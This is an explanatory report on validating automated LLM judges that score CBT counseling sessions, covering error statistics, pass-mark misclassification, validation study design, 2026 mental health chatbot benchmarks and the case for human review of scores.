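Even a fairly weak judge can help choose sessions for review. Suppose 50 of a clinic's 1,000 sessions are seriously poor, and the judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Experts then review 135 sessions and find 40 of the poor ones. If they had picked 135 sessions at random, they would have found about seven. But the judge misses the other ten, which are hard to find. A random 100 of the unflagged sessions would contain about one of them on average, and none nearly a third of the time.

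Feedback to a counselor requires accuracy on individual skills, since a total score doesn't show which ones to practice. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Assessment of Core CBT Skills (ACCS)* (2016) presents a rating scale for both formative feedback, which helps a therapist improve, and summative feedback, which records whether the therapist has met a standard. A judge may be accurate enough for formative feedback but not for summative, because a counselor who was in the room can ignore a comment that is plainly wrong. Errors that recur every week are more harmful. If a judge never recognizes complex reflections, a counselor who already uses plenty of them will keep getting feedback to add more.

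### What averaging removes

Trials and chatbot comparisons use averages over many sessions, which reduce random errors but not leniency. For t therapists with s sessions each, the typical error of the average is:

typical error = √(B² + T²/t + E²/(t × s))

B is the judge's general leniency. T is the spread of its errors about particular therapists, such as one whose accent causes transcription errors. E is the spread of its remaining errors. Suppose these are 3, 2 and 4.7 points on the CTRS. The typical error is then 5.9 points for a single session and 3.1 for the average of 100 sessions from 20 therapists, and averaging more sessions cannot bring it below 3.

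If the judge is equally lenient to both treatments in a trial, the 3-point error cancels out when they are compared. If it is lenient only to the warmer-sounding treatment, the difference is wrong by 3 points however large the trial is. Experts therefore need to rate some sessions from each treatment, so that the trial team can use prediction-powered inference to correct each average separately. Random error also increases the number of sessions needed. With a reliability of 0.59, a trial needs about 1.7 times as many sessions to detect the same difference in fidelity as it would with perfect ratings.

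Chatbot developers can generate thousands of conversations, so random error becomes very small and small biases can decide the ranking. With 500 conversations per chatbot and a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error for the difference between two chatbots is about 1 point. If two chatbots were equally adherent, a judge that gives 2 extra points for a cheerful style would rate the cheerful one significantly higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends hiding which model wrote each response, randomizing the order of responses and controlling for their length.

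Sometimes a fair comparison of models ends in a tie. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compared 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, using LLM judges from three companies, and found no statistically significant differences among the leading models.

Sword Health (2025) tested whether the judge for its MindEval benchmark ranked therapy sessions and systems in the same order as human experts. This is the right kind of test for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the judge can accurately apply a pass mark.

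### A counselor near the pass mark

The usual CTRS pass mark is 40 out of 66, but the mark on Miller's revised scale is 22 out of 33. A developer who reports pass rates should therefore specify which version they used.

Suppose scores on the 66-point scale have a standard deviation of 8 and a reliability of 0.59, the figure from the 1986 evaluation. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a score and the true score, is:

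standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 8 × √0.41 = 5.1

A counselor with a true score of 44 is 4 points, or 0.78 standard errors, above the mark of 40. If the errors are normally distributed, they will score below 40 about 22% of the time.

Averaging k sessions divides the standard error by √k if the errors are independent. The table shows the effect for the counselor at 44 and for another whose true score is 38.

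| Sessions averaged | Counselor at 44 fails | Counselor at 38 passes | Counselor at 38 passes if the judge is 3 points lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 35% | 58% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| 16 | under 1% | 6% | 78% |

Extra sessions make both mistakes rarer when the judge is unbiased. A lenient judge's average settles at 41 instead of 38, so extra sessions make the wrong pass more likely. A program should therefore measure and correct leniency before paying for more sessions.

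These figures assume that a counselor performs equally well in every session. If real performance also varies between sessions, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the counselor at 44 fails 29% of the time on one session and 13% on the average of four. Four sessions with the same easy client would help less than four with different clients.

Human certification is often based on little material too. For the last step of CBT certification, the Beck Institute's *Work Sample Guide for Certification* (2022) requires one recorded session and a written account of the same client and treatment. The written account gives assessors some of the context that a recording lacks, so any automated judge used for certification should have it as well.

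### How to run a validation study

Suppose a training program wants a judge to help certify CBT therapists. Before testing the judge, the program should write down how it will use the scores and how many wrong passes and wrong failures it will accept. Otherwise, it will probably find some statistic afterward that makes the judge look good.

The program should draw the test sessions at random from its own recordings, with the usual microphones, transcription software, clients and languages. It could take three sessions from each of 60 therapists, each with a different client, for a total of 180. If poor sessions are rare, it can add more of them, but it should report the results for the random sample separately because the added sessions would widen the range of quality and raise the ICC.

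At least two trained experts, including some from outside the program, should score every session without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. They should also note what they saw the therapist do, so the program can tell whether two experts disagreed about what happened or about how much it mattered. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) studied experts' CTRS ratings of one session from each of six therapists. Experts whose views of specific behaviors departed from the consensus tended to give more discrepant competence scores.

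If the experts agree very poorly, the study should stop there, because the program can't learn much about the judge until it improves the rubric or the training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Djordjevic, Dadlani and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate language models' responses with a calibrated rubric, and found ICCs as low as 0.087. If that is one expert's reliability, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate at only about 0.3 with that expert.

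Next, the program fixes the model version, the prompt, the number of items per prompt and the transcription software. It can compare alternatives beforehand on sessions by other therapists, but not on the 180 test sessions. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which turns clinicians' judgments into safety rules for mental health chatbots, set aside 500 prompts to confirm the effects of revising its rules. The program should also run the judge several times on the test sessions to see how much its scores vary.

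The results should cover each item as well as the total. Young and Beck (1980) call the halo effect the most serious problem they had observed in raters in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, so it is worth checking whether the judge's item scores rise and fall together more than the experts' do. For each item, the program needs the average signed difference, correlation, and absolute agreement between the judge and experts, and the same figures for pairs of experts. For certification, it also needs the number of wrong passes and wrong failures among therapists near the passing score.

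Some item results will rest on very few cases. In a pilot with 19 cases, *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* found a kappa of 1.0 between two raters on whether a chatbot stayed within its limits on medication, but only one case was positive. Across 94 cases, five were positive and kappa was 0.883. The paper marks both figures as fragile, and other researchers could easily do the same.

The 180 sessions also contain less information than 180 unrelated ones, because the judge may make the same error about a therapist each time. The effective number is approximately:

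effective sessions = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of sessions, m is the number per therapist and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on sessions by the same therapist. If ρ is 0.3, the 180 sessions provide about as much information as 112 independent sessions. If the differences between the judge's and experts' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the estimate of the judge's leniency has a margin of error of 1.1 points.

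A judge's average leniency across all sessions can hide a problem with one language or client group. Suppose 30 of the 180 sessions are in Spanish. The margin of error for those alone is about 2.7 points, so the judge could be 2 points too strict with Spanish-speaking therapists and the study would probably miss it. The program would need about 180 Spanish sessions to measure leniency in Spanish as precisely as in the full sample. A smaller program could leave Spanish sessions to human raters until it has enough.

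Researchers can use the GRRAS checklist to report agreement studies and TRIPOD-LLM to report studies that develop or evaluate language models. A completed checklist makes a study easier to assess, but the study can still be too small. Cardozo and colleagues published both checklists for a study of only two sessions. Once the judge is in use, the program needs reference sessions to detect changes in the judge's scoring.

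### What benchmark builders checked in 2026

Several groups published mental health benchmarks for chatbots in 2026. Their methods are useful for planning a fidelity study, although the benchmarks do not test adherence.

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger checks for *K-Bench*, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. Six clinicians practiced on five transcripts and then rated 151 more, with at least three ratings for each. The judge, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did.

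Comparing a judge with a consensus favors the judge, as comparing it with a panel's average does. Suppose each clinician answers 94.4% of yes-or-no items correctly and errs independently. Two clinicians would then agree on 0.944² + 0.056², or 89.4%, of items. But each would match a perfect consensus on 94.4%, about as often as the judge matched the real one.

The 94.2% also combines easy items with hard ones and doesn't correct for chance. The judge matched the consensus on every item about clinical judgment, but the chatbots on the public leaderboard averaged 99.8 out of 100 on that dimension. If the 151 transcripts were similar, a judge that always gave full marks would do almost as well on these items. Risk exploration is a better test because scores varied widely. On those items, agreement was 87.0% for the judge and 82.1% for pairs of clinicians. The researchers kept some transcripts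 out of prompt tuning, but the published percentages cover all 151 transcripts, not just the held-out ones.

Percent agreement is easier to interpret alongside kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, measures whether chatbots support or undermine users' well-being, learning and independence. Its judge matched the majority of experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Together these figures imply that chance agreement was 50%, so the judge could not have reached 83.3% by favoring one answer.

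MentalHealthBench covers more ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop the benchmark. According to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

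*DistressBench* (2026), on crisis support, also uses separate criteria for each case. A language model drafts them, and a licensed clinician edits and approves them. Each case has 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 20.

Criteria written for one conversation are suited to judging whether a chatbot helped a particular user. They are less suited to measuring adherence, because a protocol requires the same elements in every session, such as an agenda and a homework review. A reply to a worried parent can meet every criterion written for that conversation and contain no CBT. Even when experts help write the criteria, an automated grader's ratings must be compared with the experts' own to show that it applies the criteria as they would.

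Chatbots can do well on *K-Bench* without trying to follow any treatment protocol, which illustrates the difference between good support and adherence. The default prompt told chatbots only to be "a helpful assistant", and many scored highly with it. A prompt for emotional support improved the combined risk score in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37.

The builders also tried to make their results trustworthy in different ways. Transluce tested 77 model variants on simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It used human labeling to check its judges and released more than a million of the judges' ratings. Vowels and colleagues withheld their transcripts and exact judge prompts so that developers could not train on them. Outsiders can look for errors in Transluce's ratings, but developers may find its test easier to exploit. A certification program could publish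 its validation data and keep the sessions for future tests private.

### Should a person review every score?

The case for expert review of every session is strongest in certification. A candidate can lose a job because of a mistaken failing grade, and candidates should be able to ask a person who watched the session to explain the result. An expert may also know context that the automated judge lacks.

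The main argument against having an expert score each session in full is that, at $100 to $125 per rating, it uses up most of what automation saves. An expert could also easily replace a good automated score with a worse one if they were only as reliable as the six CBT tutors in Roth and colleagues' study, who had an ICC of 0.42.

Reading only the judge's explanation and its quoted passages is much faster, but the reviewer can't find a good homework review that the judge overlooked and may too readily accept the judge's conclusion. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a computer's mistakes automation bias, and have documented it in aviation and radiology. Nobody appears to have measured it among people reviewing automated fidelity scores. Cardozo and colleagues recommend that a model code the messages first and flag sessions for experts, who would keep responsibility for the harder judgments.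 Their coders never saw the model's codes, so the study can't show how much those codes would have changed the coders' decisions.

A program could run a small experiment to test how much the judge's score sways reviewers, showing them at random the judge's real score, that score raised by 6 points, or no score. If the raised score lifts the reviewers' own ratings by 3 points on average, they are moving halfway toward the judge. A counselor who deserves 37 but whom the judge scored at 43 would then get about 40, which is enough to pass. Having reviewers commit to their own score first would prevent this, but it costs as much as an ordinary expert rating.

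Reviewing only the uncertain cases is cheaper, but it may save less than expected. With a standard error of 5.1 points, a counselor whose true score is on one side of the mark will score more than 8.4 points past it on the other side at most 5% of the time. To keep errors this rare, a program would have an expert review every counselor who scores between about 32 and 48, which is 71% of them if the average counselor scores 40. Scoring four sessions per counselor narrows the range to between 36 and 44, which still includes 47% of counselors. Experts would also need to review a few of the remaining cases at random, because this calculation assumes that the judge isn't lenient.
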